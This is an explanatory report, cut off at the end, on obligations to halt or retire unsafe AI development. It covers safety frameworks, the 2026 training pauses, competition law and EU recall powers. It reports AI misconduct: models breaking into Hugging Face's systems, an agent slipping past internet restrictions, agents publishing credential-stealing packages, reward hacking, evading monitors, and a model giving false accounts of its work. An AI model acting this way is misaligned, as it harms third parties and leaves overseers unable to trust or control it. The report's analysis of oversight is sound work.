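# Obligations to halt or retire unsafe AI development, and who bears the cost

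## What does it mean to halt or retire a line of AI development?

Halting a line of AI development means pausing or permanently ending a continuing effort to build some kind of AI model or capability. Examples of a line include one company's series of flagship models and research toward AI that can do AI research by itself. Retiring a model is narrower. The owner permanently ends the model's use, then either keeps or destroys the file that contains it.

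*Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two AI companies suspended some of their training in the summer of 2026. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, did so for two weeks after several of its models broke into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face, during an internal test. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, did so for several weeks after two incidents, one of which involved unauthorized actions by a Claude model in a British government security test. How far the work has gone largely determines what such a halt achieves, what it wastes and whether anyone can undo it.

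### How developers build a frontier model, and where they can stop

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. It consists of weights, the numbers that set the strength of the connections in a neural network. A training program, rather than a programmer, sets these numbers by repeatedly showing the network examples, measuring its mistakes and adjusting the weights. The result is a file, and whoever holds it can copy, store or delete it, or run it with enough computing power.

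The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the work of more than 100 independent experts, divides development into six stages, though in practice developers overlap and repeat them. In the first stage, developers and hired data workers collect, clean and filter enormous numbers of examples, mostly from the internet, and can leave out dangerous knowledge. A developer who stops at this stage has lost little except the wages paid for this work.

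Pre-training comes next and takes weeks or months. It uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialized chips, which some developers own and others rent, and it produces a "base model" that has broad knowledge but hasn't yet been trained in how to respond to users. A developer can decline to start the run or stop it partway. Developers routinely save copies of the weights during the run, so an interrupted run can resume from the last copy. Developers who rent their chips still owe the rent in either case.

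In post-training, developers refine the base model by training it further on chosen examples and by using reinforcement learning, in which the training program rewards good outputs and penalizes bad ones. This takes less computing than pre-training but much more human labor. Developers alternate post-training with tests until the results meet their specification, so it is a natural stage at which to discover a fault and stop. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, recent gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computing when the model is used. A rule that stopped only large pre-training runs would miss much of that progress.

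*Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) treats restrictions on training, post-training and inference (running a finished model) as separate powers that a government might need. Once a dangerous model exists, a limit on training comes too late, and the government has to control the model's use.

The developer then builds a product around the model by adding a chat interface, filters that block harmful requests, and tools such as web access. Because engineers can change these parts without changing the weights, they make many repairs this way.

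A company can deploy a model internally, for its own work, or externally. Outsiders know little about internal use, and a model can be dangerous before its release, as the Hugging Face break-in showed when it came from a test inside OpenAI. A company that releases a model can keep the weights and sell access, which it can later switch off, or it can publish the weights for anyone to download. No one can recall published weights, and users can remove the safeguards and run the model without oversight. The last stage, monitoring and updating a model in use, therefore gives a developer real control only over weights it has kept private.

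### The forms of stopping, from mildest to most severe

A **waiting period** can be ended by a decision alone, and it can be very short. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI introduced monitoring tools that alert its staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity by a model, and that pause the activity automatically if the staff cannot resolve the alert in that time. A longer wait gives outsiders time to examine a finished model. In June 2026, OpenAI delayed the full launch of GPT-5.6 at the US government's request and gave access only to a small group of vetted partners (CNA, *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*, 2026).

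A developer can delay training before it starts or pause a run already under way, and in both cases it loses time but can recover all of the work. Anthropic's postponement of its next model by at least six weeks, to January 2027, is a delay. OpenAI paused training of its most powerful models in September 2026, after an AI agent found a gap in its internet restrictions and queried a public chatbot. The company had resumed by mid-November, with internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

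In a **held release**, a company builds a model but keeps it from the public, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. Because the company still has the weights, it can reverse the decision at any time, but the weights could also be stolen or the model could cause trouble during internal use.

**Withdrawal** means that a developer ends access to a model people already use. Anthropic cut off all users of Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 12, 2026, after a US export-control order, and began restoring access on July 1. Withdrawal is reversible as long as the weights have stayed private, though customers may have moved elsewhere in the meantime. Some of the model's abilities can also survive in other models through distillation, in which developers train a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher", sometimes with as few as 1,000 examples. The student models keep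 working after the teacher is switched off.

Most permanent retirements of AI models so far have had nothing to do with danger. Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones, according to *Model deprecations*, its guide for customers. The weights usually survive. In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Haggstrom quotes Anthropic's promise to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least the lifetime of the company. Claude Opus 3, which Anthropic retired on January 5, 2026, stayed available to paying users, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic can't stop humanizing its AI models*. Calling a retirement "permanent" therefore states only what the company intends, and Anthropic hopes to make its past models public again some day. Keeping the weights helps researchers who want to study old models, but if the owner retired a model because it was dangerous,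 it also leaves a risk that someone could steal them.

**Deletion of weights and data.** US regulators have ordered companies to delete models built from unlawfully obtained data, a remedy lawyers call model disgorgement. Nobody can restore weights after the last copy is gone, but a developer that still has its data, code and staff can pay to train a close equivalent, which is one reason to delete the data too.

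**A ban on the research itself** covers work that has not yet produced a model. Barnett and colleagues include a ban on specific lines of algorithmic research among their measures, meaning work on better methods rather than bigger machines. To enforce it, they suggest monitoring researchers' computers and tracking key personnel. They give *A Narrow Path* as an example of a plan with such bans. This 2024 proposal by Miotti and colleagues aims to prevent artificial superintelligence for two decades, partly by forbidding AI that improves itself. Barnett and colleagues also want any halt to be reversible once safety is assured. A legislature can repeal a ban quickly, but the research teams may have scattered by then. A ban also cannot erase what people have already learned, so it works best before the key ideas are widely known.

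A more severe stop does not always protect people better. Deleting a company's copy of a model whose weights are already public would hurt the company and protect nobody, while a two-week pause at the right moment might prevent a break-in.

### A dangerous model and a dangerous line

GPT-6.1 Astra wrote better than its predecessor and could handle more complex work without help. But in OpenAI's tests it sometimes gave false accounts of what it had done, continued with a task without asking permission, or tried to use outside tools when that could be unsafe, as Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* described on September 28, 2026. OpenAI dropped the release but hoped to reuse the base model for later GPT-6 models, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model*. Seven weeks later OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, so it had halted one model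 without ending the line of development.

That is a reasonable outcome if the fault lies in one model and the developer can repair it. Sometimes the repair does not involve changing the weights. Anthropic dealt with the weakness behind the June withdrawal by training a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the classifier blocked the technique in over 99% of cases but also flagged harmless coding requests more often.

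A fault is harder to correct when it comes from the way a developer builds its models. Both OpenAI and Anthropic traced their summer incidents partly to their reinforcement learning environments, the practice tasks on which models train. If a model can earn a high score by cheating, training will strengthen the cheating, a problem known as reward hacking. Correcting one model then does little for the next one trained on the same tasks. GPT-6 Astra, the model before GPT-6.1, raised a similar worry. OpenAI acknowledged that it was harder to monitor in tests of whether it could evade oversight. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reported that much of the discussion concerned whether OpenAI's training methods would make future models harder to monitor as well. A developer that finds the faulty method can still replace it and keep the line.

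There is a case for abandoning a line of development when no known safeguard would make its products acceptable. Anthropic's chief executive accepts a version of this principle. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) says his company would stop if it ever came to believe that safe AI was impossible, though he calls stopping or pausing AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because he does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first. He also proposes a legal speed limit on one line, full recursive self-improvement, in which AI models build their own successors with little or no human involvement.

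The principle is hard to apply. "No known safeguard" describes only what is known today, and someone may invent the safeguard a year later, which is a reason to prefer a halt with a review date to a permanent ban. The evidence from testing is also weak. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that pre-release tests do not reliably predict how a model will perform in the world, and that models increasingly distinguish tests from real use. A developer could keep fixing faults until its models pass every test and still have a line of development that it should retire.

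A regulator also has to decide where a line begins and ends. If it defines the line narrowly, such as the GPT-6 series, the developer can continue the work under another name, while a definition as broad as "AI agents that act without supervision" covers a lot of harmless software.

### What a stop costs, and who may bear it

Developing a leading system from scratch cost hundreds of millions of dollars by early 2026, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A developer keeps most of that money if it stops before training, but has spent nearly all of it just before release. Stopping at that point prevents the developer from earning back what it has already spent. Stopping also has other costs, several of which can shift from the party that first bears them to someone else.

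| Kind of cost | What it includes | Who meets it first | Where it can move |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money already spent | Chips, electricity, data and wages that went into the model | The developer and its shareholders | Lenders, if the developer cannot repay its loans |
| Payments still owed | Long-term contracts for computing capacity, often due whether or not the developer uses it | The developer | Data-center owners and chip suppliers, if the developer defaults; other electricity users, if a utility has built for a data center that now stands idle |
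| Lost revenue | Subscriptions and usage fees | The developer and its shareholders | Workers, through layoffs; taxpayers, through lower tax receipts |
| Clean-up | Investigating incidents, repairing damage, securing or deleting copies | The developer, or the victims of an incident | Taxpayers, if the developer is insolvent |
| Lost benefits | Work that customers can no longer do, studies that researchers cannot repeat | Customers and researchers | The customers' own clients |
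| Advantage passed to rivals | Customers, staff and technical lead | The developer and its shareholders | The public, if the rival is less careful |

When a business customer moves from one developer to another, the second gains the revenue the first loses, so society as a whole may lose little. Society loses more when a customer has no adequate substitute. Even routine retirements cause some loss of this kind. Anthropic acknowledges that users who value a particular model have to migrate, and that researchers lose access to it for comparative studies.

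How much a halt helps rivals depends on how many developers stop together. Leading US developers are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to twelve months behind American ones, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. A six-week delay would give up nearly half of a three-month lead over another US developer, but about a tenth to a quarter of the lead over Chinese developers. If a rule stopped every American developer at once, none would lose ground to the others, and only the lead over Chinese developers would matter.

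A short halt need not lead to layoffs. While it delays training its latest AI model, Anthropic is moving more than 100 employees to safety projects. But because the company is now publicly traded, losses from a halt can reach anyone who owns its stock, rather than only a few private investors. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* reported that Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19, 2026 raised $81 billion, the largest such sale on record.

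A developer that stops voluntarily chooses these costs, at least for itself. When a developer would rather continue, disputes arise over whether anyone may require it to stop, what limits apply to that power, and who bears the costs.

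## Have developers bound themselves to stop, and do they?

Most leading AI developers have promised in writing to stop work on a model that becomes too dangerous. The companies themselves wrote these promises, decide when the conditions apply, and can change the text. Anthropic removed the best-known promise of this kind in February 2026. That summer, both Anthropic and OpenAI paused some of their training anyway.

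### What the companies signed in Seoul

Sixteen companies, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each agreed to publish a safety framework that sets out which severe risks it tests for, how much risk it would consider intolerable, and what it will do as a model approaches that point. Each also promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it cannot bring the risk below its own threshold.

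The wording of the Seoul commitments is strong because it covers building a model as well as releasing it. But the commitments are voluntary, and signatories set their own thresholds, judge whether a model has crossed them, and face no penalty for breaking their promise. How much the promise restricts a company therefore depends on what that company put in its framework.

### How Anthropic's promise changed

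Anthropic published the first such framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. The policy grouped safeguards into tiers called AI Safety Levels and required higher tiers for more capable models. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original clause, under which the tier system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if the models' abilities outran the safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still called the policy "a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards.

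Anthropic's promise always had an exception, which Williams and Freund found in a footnote, according to their analysis *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research group GovAI. In 2023 Anthropic reserved the right to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless developer heading toward imminent global catastrophe. In 2024 it widened the exception to any case where another developer was about to pass one of Anthropic's danger thresholds without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic could then have lowered its own safeguards while urging the US government to act. Many people nevertheless took the promise to be binding, and Williams and Freund fault Anthropic for not correcting them.

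Version 3.0, dated February 24, 2026, removed the promise. Anthropic's main argument was that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong safeguards, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. An Anthropic executive told TIME that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark repeated in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

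Anthropic (2026) gave two further reasons in the post that announced the change. First, it had proved hard to tell whether a model had crossed the company's thresholds. Its models now passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, but those tests did not show that the risk was high. Stronger models were out before slower laboratory trials could finish. Second, it said that no single company could meet the highest security standards. It cited a report by the research institute RAND, which found that protecting model weights against the most capable state hackers is "currently not possible".

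Williams and Freund add that any rule requiring a company to pause once it declares that a model has crossed a threshold would give the company a reason not to declare it.

Anthropic's two remaining promises to delay are in an appendix. Both concern "highly capable" models and depend on what competitors do. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on July 8, defines such a model as one that could replace all of the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or one that comes with a doubling of the pace of AI progress, probably because AI is doing the research. If Anthropic is about to have such a model and has clear evidence that no competitor soon will, it promises to delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained. That promise lapses once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. Under *Responsible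 Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), if Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make the same argument for its own, it will delay until it matches them.

Neither promise covers a close race in which at least one developer is careless, the situation Anthropic gave as its reason for the change. Anthropic is free to stop in that situation but has not promised to. After readers questioned the new text, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit, and by Version 3.4 it had written that it "would strongly consider pausing" in other cases too.

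Anthropic's chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, a designated employee, make the final decision on whether work goes ahead. If their case rests largely on the argument that rivals' models are just as risky, they also need approval from the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to protect the company's public mission. The board can amend the whole policy after consulting the trust. About once a year, Anthropic also commissions an outside review, which checks whether the company followed its procedures but does not assess whether its decisions were good.

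### The other frameworks

Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have adopted similar frameworks since 2023. These frameworks include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework, and Microsoft's Frontier Governance Framework. The table compares the 2025 versions of these three with Anthropic's July 2026 version.

| Developer | What triggers a stop | Stopping clause | Who decides | What lets the company out |
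|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (July 2026) | A "highly capable" model, if Anthropic has a clear lead or all its rivals are careful | "We will delay AI development and deployment as needed" | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer, sometimes with the board and the trust | The loss of its lead, or a careless rival |
| OpenAI (April 2025) | A model with "Critical" ability in biology and chemistry, cyberattack or AI self-improvement, before OpenAI has specified adequate safeguards | "halt further development" | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | OpenAI may adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards |
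| Google DeepMind (February 2025) | A model near a "critical capability level" for which available safeguards may not be enough | Its response may include putting deployment or development "on hold" | Internal governance councils | A hold is optional, and Google may take account of whether other developers adopt similar measures |
| Microsoft (February 2025) | A risk that Microsoft cannot sufficiently reduce | "we will pause development and deployment" | Executive officers or their delegates | Microsoft decides what counts as sufficient |

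Microsoft's wording is the firmest of the four, though its force depends heavily on what "sufficiently" means. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all leave room to do less if their competitors do less. Each company's exception is understandable by itself, but together they mean that one careless developer could release several others from their promises at once, when a stop would matter most.

### What developers did in 2026

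Incidents and executives' judgment prompted the pauses of 2026 more than capability thresholds did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the Hugging Face break-in forced his company to pause training, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. For two weeks, the company suspended reinforcement learning on models it intended to deploy, rather than all training, while it secured its research environments and extended its monitoring. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* reported that OpenAI's largest planned training run was still on hold after that. Meta was speeding up in the same week, and competition of this kind makes it harder for a developer to pause.

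Nolan reported that Anthropic disclosed its own pause at the start of September, along with changes meant to last longer. The company built a system that scans a model's actions during a task, blocks anything that looks like an attempt to escape the test environment, and alerts a human. It also cut off most outgoing internet traffic from its computing clusters by default, and had moved about 150 product engineers to security work since April.

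The company had already delayed a release for longer, holding back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this probably gave up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", as quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a software engineer's critical blog post.

On November 30, Anthropic announced that it would delay pretraining its next model, which it had planned to start that month. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that the company wants time to protect its weights better and to improve alignment, meaning how reliably a model behaves as its developers intend. It is reviewing its training data and practice tasks, and it now requires tightly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models. If the improvements fall short in January, it intends to wait longer. Smaller-scale research continues.

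On the same day, Anthropic announced an experimental waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model in research aimed at making future models more capable. During the wait, it may use the model for safety and security research once it has judged the model safe for internal use. The wait gives human researchers some time to study a new model before the company uses it to help build the next one.

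### How much time the delays buy

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, estimated the effects of both measures the next day. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) estimates that the six-week delay in pretraining postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days, or about 5 to 7% of the delay.

The forecasters got this figure from a computer simulation of AI progress, which they ran with and without the delay. In the simulation, computing power and research by humans and AI models lead to better training methods. Better methods lead to stronger models, which then do more of the research. Many of the inputs are uncertain, so the results vary widely, and the group reports the middle result. The effect is small largely because Anthropic postponed a training run but continued its research. Its staff and existing models keep finding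 improvements, which the company can use when the run begins. Lifland thinks the simulation slightly underestimates the effect.

The 14-day wait has a larger effect, provided Anthropic keeps to it throughout the time AI is speeding up its own development. Lifland's median estimate is a delay of about two weeks to the full automation of AI research and about four weeks to the automation of nearly all office work. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait delays superintelligence by 37 days. They explain that researchers would keep working with the best model already in use, which is only slightly weaker than the new one.

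All of these figures depend on one model of how AI speeds up AI research, so the second calculation is not independent support for the first. They also leave out what Anthropic wanted the time for. If six weeks of work prevents someone from stealing the weights, the delay was worthwhile even if it barely changed when any capability arrived. But the estimates do undermine the idea that delays of this size give society much longer to prepare. Amodei has argued that an extra year or two before critical capabilities could greatly reduce the danger, and nothing Anthropic or OpenAI did in 2026 comes close to adding that much time.

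### Why a company might not stop alone

The usual explanation for such short pauses is the prisoner's dilemma. Every developer might prefer that they all slow down, but each does better by continuing, whatever the others do. A company that stops alone loses customers and staff, and the danger remains if its rivals build the same thing a few months later.

This argument assumes that rivals do not depend on the company that stops, but Chinese developers partly do. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* puts the Chinese lag at six to seven months, and estimates that it would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not use distillation or copy methods that American companies have already shown to work. If American companies held back their new models, Chinese developers would have less to learn from. ChinaTalk concludes that a slowdown would use up part of the American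 lead but probably not all of it. This conclusion is about the whole US industry, and is less reassuring for a single company with an American rival close behind.

People who agree that the danger is extreme still disagree about whether a developer should stop alone. The blogger Scott Alexander wants a global pause but argues against "SURA", his abbreviation for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". In *Scott Alexander’s Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, the AI commentator Mowshowitz summarizes Alexander as arguing that a global pause will probably not happen, and that if it doesn't, persuading the most careful developers to leave the race will have made the world worse off. Mowshowitz replies that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason to continue. Much depends on whether having a careful company at the front makes the outcome safer, and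 there is little direct evidence on that.

#### Competition law

Companies could escape the dilemma by agreeing to stop together, but US competition law is an obstacle. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade, and an agreement among competitors to limit output is a standard example. In 1978 an association of engineers told the Supreme Court that it had banned competitive bidding because price competition would lead to unsafe structures. The Court rejected this defense, holding that competitors may not justify such an agreement by claiming that competition itself is dangerous.

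A pause could fare better in court if it looked more like a shared safety standard, for example if it were tied to a specific test that a model had failed. Judges usually weigh the benefits of such standards against their harm to competition, but it is uncertain whether they would treat an agreement to stop training as one. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and says they will need government support. Congress could grant an exemption, or the Justice Department could state in advance that it would not challenge a particular plan, though such a statement would not prevent private lawsuits.

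Competition law allows a company to pause on its own, or in response to a rival's pause, provided the two made no agreement. It also generally allows competitors to petition the government together, even for rules that would restrain them all.

#### Duties to shareholders

Directors answer to shareholders, but this limits their power to halt a profitable project less than people often claim. Many large US companies are incorporated in Delaware, where courts apply the business judgment rule. They presume that directors acted in the company's interest if they were properly informed, acted in good faith and had no personal stake in the decision, and they do not replace the directors' judgment with their own. Directors can justify a pause by pointing to lawsuits, stolen weights, lost trust or harsh regulation, which would not have been hard after the Hugging Face break-in.

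The rule has a limit. In 2010 a Delaware court ruled against the directors of the classified-advertising site Craigslist, who had defended a measure against a minority shareholder partly by saying they did not want to run the company for profit. The board of an ordinary corporation could have trouble if it announced that it was giving up shareholder value altogether to protect humanity.

Anthropic and OpenAI's operating company are public benefit corporations. Delaware law requires their directors to balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company materially affects, and the public benefit named in its charter. Directors satisfy that duty if their decision is informed and disinterested and some person of sound judgment would have made it, which gives them ample room to stop development.

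The law rarely prevents directors of a public benefit corporation from halting dangerous work, but it rarely requires them to halt it either. Members of the public have no right to sue the company for balancing profit and public benefit badly. Only shareholders can, and in a listed company they need to own 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less. Investors do put pressure on directors, but mostly through the share price and shareholder votes, and Anthropic has been publicly exposed to both only since its stock market debut in November.

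### Plans for stopping together

Alaga and Schuett (2023) proposed a plan for a joint stop in *Coordinated pausing*, well before companies wanted one. Developers would test their models for dangerous abilities, and a developer whose model failed would pause certain research and tell the others, who would then pause related work. Together they would study the ability that had caused the failure and add safeguards, and each would resume only after meeting agreed safety conditions.

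The plan gives developers much less to lose by reporting a dangerous result, since doing so no longer gives their rivals a lead. Alaga and Schuett described four ways to run it. Developers could pause voluntarily under public pressure, sign an agreement with each other, hire the same auditor and agree to stop if any client's model failed, or follow a legal requirement. The agreements raise the competition-law problem, while a purely voluntary version leaves each developer free not to pause. All four depend on tests that can tell a dangerous model from a safe one, and Anthropic's experience with biology suggests that expecting such tests was optimistic.

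In a July 2026 open letter called "Pacing the Frontier", employees of the leading US developers asked the government to back international work on the technology and rules it would take to control the speed of automated AI development. The letter does not ask anyone to slow down yet. Fist and Khan, in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?*, put the number of signatories at more than 1,300. They included Anthropic co-founders Amodei, Jared Kaplan and Jack Clark, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

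The letter's signatories wrote that "intense competitive pressure" prevents any one company from slowing down alone. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the letter within hours. The endorsements required no sacrifice or commitment, but they made it harder for either company to later oppose a mechanism for slowing down together. Anthropic has since said it wants the industry to adopt a "lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing" as soon as possible. It presumably included "lawful" because of competition law.

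### A precedent or an obligation?

The case for voluntary promises is that they spread, a process Amodei calls a "Race to the Top." He says, for instance, that when a recruit joins Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then take more interest in the practice. Safety frameworks spread from Anthropic to OpenAI and Google DeepMind within months, and lawmakers in California, New York and the European Union later required developers to publish them. Anthropic also says its old policy pushed it to build better filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons.

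*Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (Karnofsky, 2024) makes the best case for letting companies rewrite their promises. Karnofsky, who later led the work on Anthropic's Version 3.0, compared early frameworks to the rough first version of a product, released to find out what is wrong with it. Mature industries take decades to develop rigorous rules, and AI developers may not have that long. He suggested that critics ask how often a company revises its framework and whether it settles the questions it left open.

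Anthropic published nine versions of its framework between September 2023 and July 2026, five of them in 2026. Some of the changes show why critics object to this freedom to revise. In 2024 the company admitted that it had finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline, and it extended the interval to six months because, it said, the shorter one led to rushed work. It also decided that an AI model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own, which would previously have triggered stricter safeguards, should only prompt further evaluation. In May 2025, the month it first activated its third tier of safeguards, it narrowed that tier's security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders. Anthropic published and explained each change, and each may have been sensible, but someone who relied on the earlier text had no way to hold the company to it.

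Critics also point out that outsiders cannot check the pauses. Tech Trenches notes that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date for pretraining, and that the company alone decides when its security is good enough to start. The 14-day wait is also hard to check, because Anthropic decides what counts as capabilities research, which must wait, and what counts as safety research, which need not. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee who co-founded a standards nonprofit, told Fortune that developers need "predictable, verifiable pacing across the frontier, not just ad hoc decisions to slow down". Independent evaluators working inside the companies could verify some of this, and both Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to let them in. Mowshowitz welcomes this but says the evaluators have less access than the companies promised.

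Others object to the conditions more than to the secrecy. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) calculates that even if six more generations of models come before a loss of control, waiting 14 days for each adds only 84 days. Amodei wants the law to impose a much longer wait on every developer, but he will not adopt it alone. Häggström finds this indefensible because he thinks a company on course to destroy the world should take any chance of delay, whatever its rivals do.

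Williams and Freund at first disliked the end of Anthropic's promise to pause, partly because breaking the promise would have drawn public scrutiny and because a real pause would have signaled to the world that the danger was serious. They had already thought Anthropic was unlikely to pause, and they came to accept the change because they thought an honest statement of limits was better than a promise the company would not keep. Within months, Anthropic paused some training without being bound to, which suggests that having or lacking a written promise was a poor guide to whether the company would pause.

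The voluntary record is a useful precedent because it shows that a leading developer can interrupt training for weeks and stay in business, and it gives lawmakers working examples to copy. But a voluntary commitment is not an obligation, because the developer that makes it can cancel it. Amodei accepts part of this, writing that "no one should trust self-regulation by large tech companies as a complete solution".

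OpenAI has made one promise that is harder to withdraw. In October 2025, when it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California to accept its corporate restructuring, it agreed that the directors of its operating company would consider only its mission, not shareholders' returns, on safety and security questions. It also agreed that a safety committee of its nonprofit parent could halt a model's release even where OpenAI's own thresholds would allow it. OpenAI cannot change those terms by publishing a new framework, but its own committee would still have to decide to halt a release.

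## Can a government order a developer to stop today?

Governments can already force a developer to take a model out of use, as the United States did in June 2026, but they have much less power over training. The European Union's AI Act and US export controls mostly govern who may have access to a model. California and New York can fine a developer but cannot make it stop. China can suspend a public AI service, though its main rules exempt models not offered to the public.

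### The European Union's power of recall

The AI Act, the EU's law on artificial intelligence, has a separate chapter on general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots and AI agents. Developers of the most capable models have extra duties because these models pose what the Act calls systemic risk, the risk of large-scale harm. The European Commission enforces the chapter through its AI Office.

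The strongest power is in the European Commission's *Article 93*. In the official text as of July 27, 2026, the Commission may request that a developer restrict a model's availability, withdraw it or recall it where this is "necessary and appropriate". The Commission may also request safeguards against systemic risk, but only if its own evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. Oddly, the article does not attach this condition to a recall. Under the European Commission's *Article 92*, the Commission can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation and request access to the model, including its source code.

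The AI Office may open a "structured dialogue" with the developer before it requests any measures. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make that offer legally binding and close the case. Most disputes would probably end this way, since a developer would rather add a safeguard than lose the European market.

The Commission can fine a developer that refuses its request. Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, puts the maximum at €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, and for a large company the percentage sets the limit. A developer with €50 billion in annual turnover could be fined up to €1.5 billion. If a model earned it more than that in Europe, ignoring the request could cost less than obeying it, at least until the Commission fined it again.

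#### How far the power reaches

The Act applies to models that a developer has placed on the EU market, and it exempts research, testing and development before that point. Stan reports that the Commission can evaluate models before release, but LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We’re Lucky* treats the Act's reach over models still in development or used only internally as uncertain. It notes an argument that a model headed for the EU market must comply from the start of its development, although the Commission cannot enforce the rules until launch. Even if that argument is right, the Commission could not use Article 93 to interrupt a training run.

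The model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face break-in was an internal one that OpenAI did not intend to release. Agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on July 9, also took part, and LawAI thinks their involvement was the more natural reason for EU law to apply. If the internal model had acted alone, the Commission might have had nothing to recall and perhaps no right to a report.

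The Commission also has to learn of a danger before it can act. Developers of the most capable models must report "serious incidents", but the Act's definition was written with finished products in mind and covers events such as deaths, disrupted infrastructure or serious harm to property. Lawyers generally read "property" as physical objects, which would leave out most cyberattacks. The Commission's guidelines add serious cybersecurity breaches, but they do not bind the courts. OpenAI reported the Hugging Face incident to the AI Office, but not an incident in May in which its agents flooded RubyGems, a public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials.

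The Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily sign to show that they comply with the Act, goes further than the Act's recall power. Signatories agree to continue developing, releasing or using a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. Otherwise, they must add safeguards, hold the model back or withdraw it before continuing. This duty covers training and internal use as well as release. But each signatory writes its own test for acceptable risk, as in the company frameworks, and a developer can decline to sign, as Meta did in 2025. The Commission has said it will focus its enforcement on whether signatories keep to the code, so it would probably question a signatory that ignored its own test.

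#### Whether the Commission has used it

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026. The Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments passed that summer, did not delay them. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the package postponed the rules for high-risk AI systems, such as those built into regulated products, to December 2027 and August 2028. The official text shows no change to Article 93.

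The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information that same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as August 24, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as August 29. In one set of requests, the AI Office asked developers about the safety and security of their models, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. It sent another set to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. If the answers are inadequate, the AI Office can then evaluate a model itself.

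On September 11, a journalist asked the Commission about the incidents involving OpenAI's agents. Its spokesman, Thomas Regnier, replied that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that this was the first time the Commission had publicly raised a recall in connection with particular incidents. A month later, Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) still described those incidents as the first test of the rules. The Commission has not announced a recall, so nobody yet knows how much evidence it would require, how long a recall would take, or whether a US developer would comply.

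### The US order of June 2026

The United States has no law that lets an official recall a dangerous AI model. It has instead used export controls, which restrict what American companies may send or reveal to foreigners.

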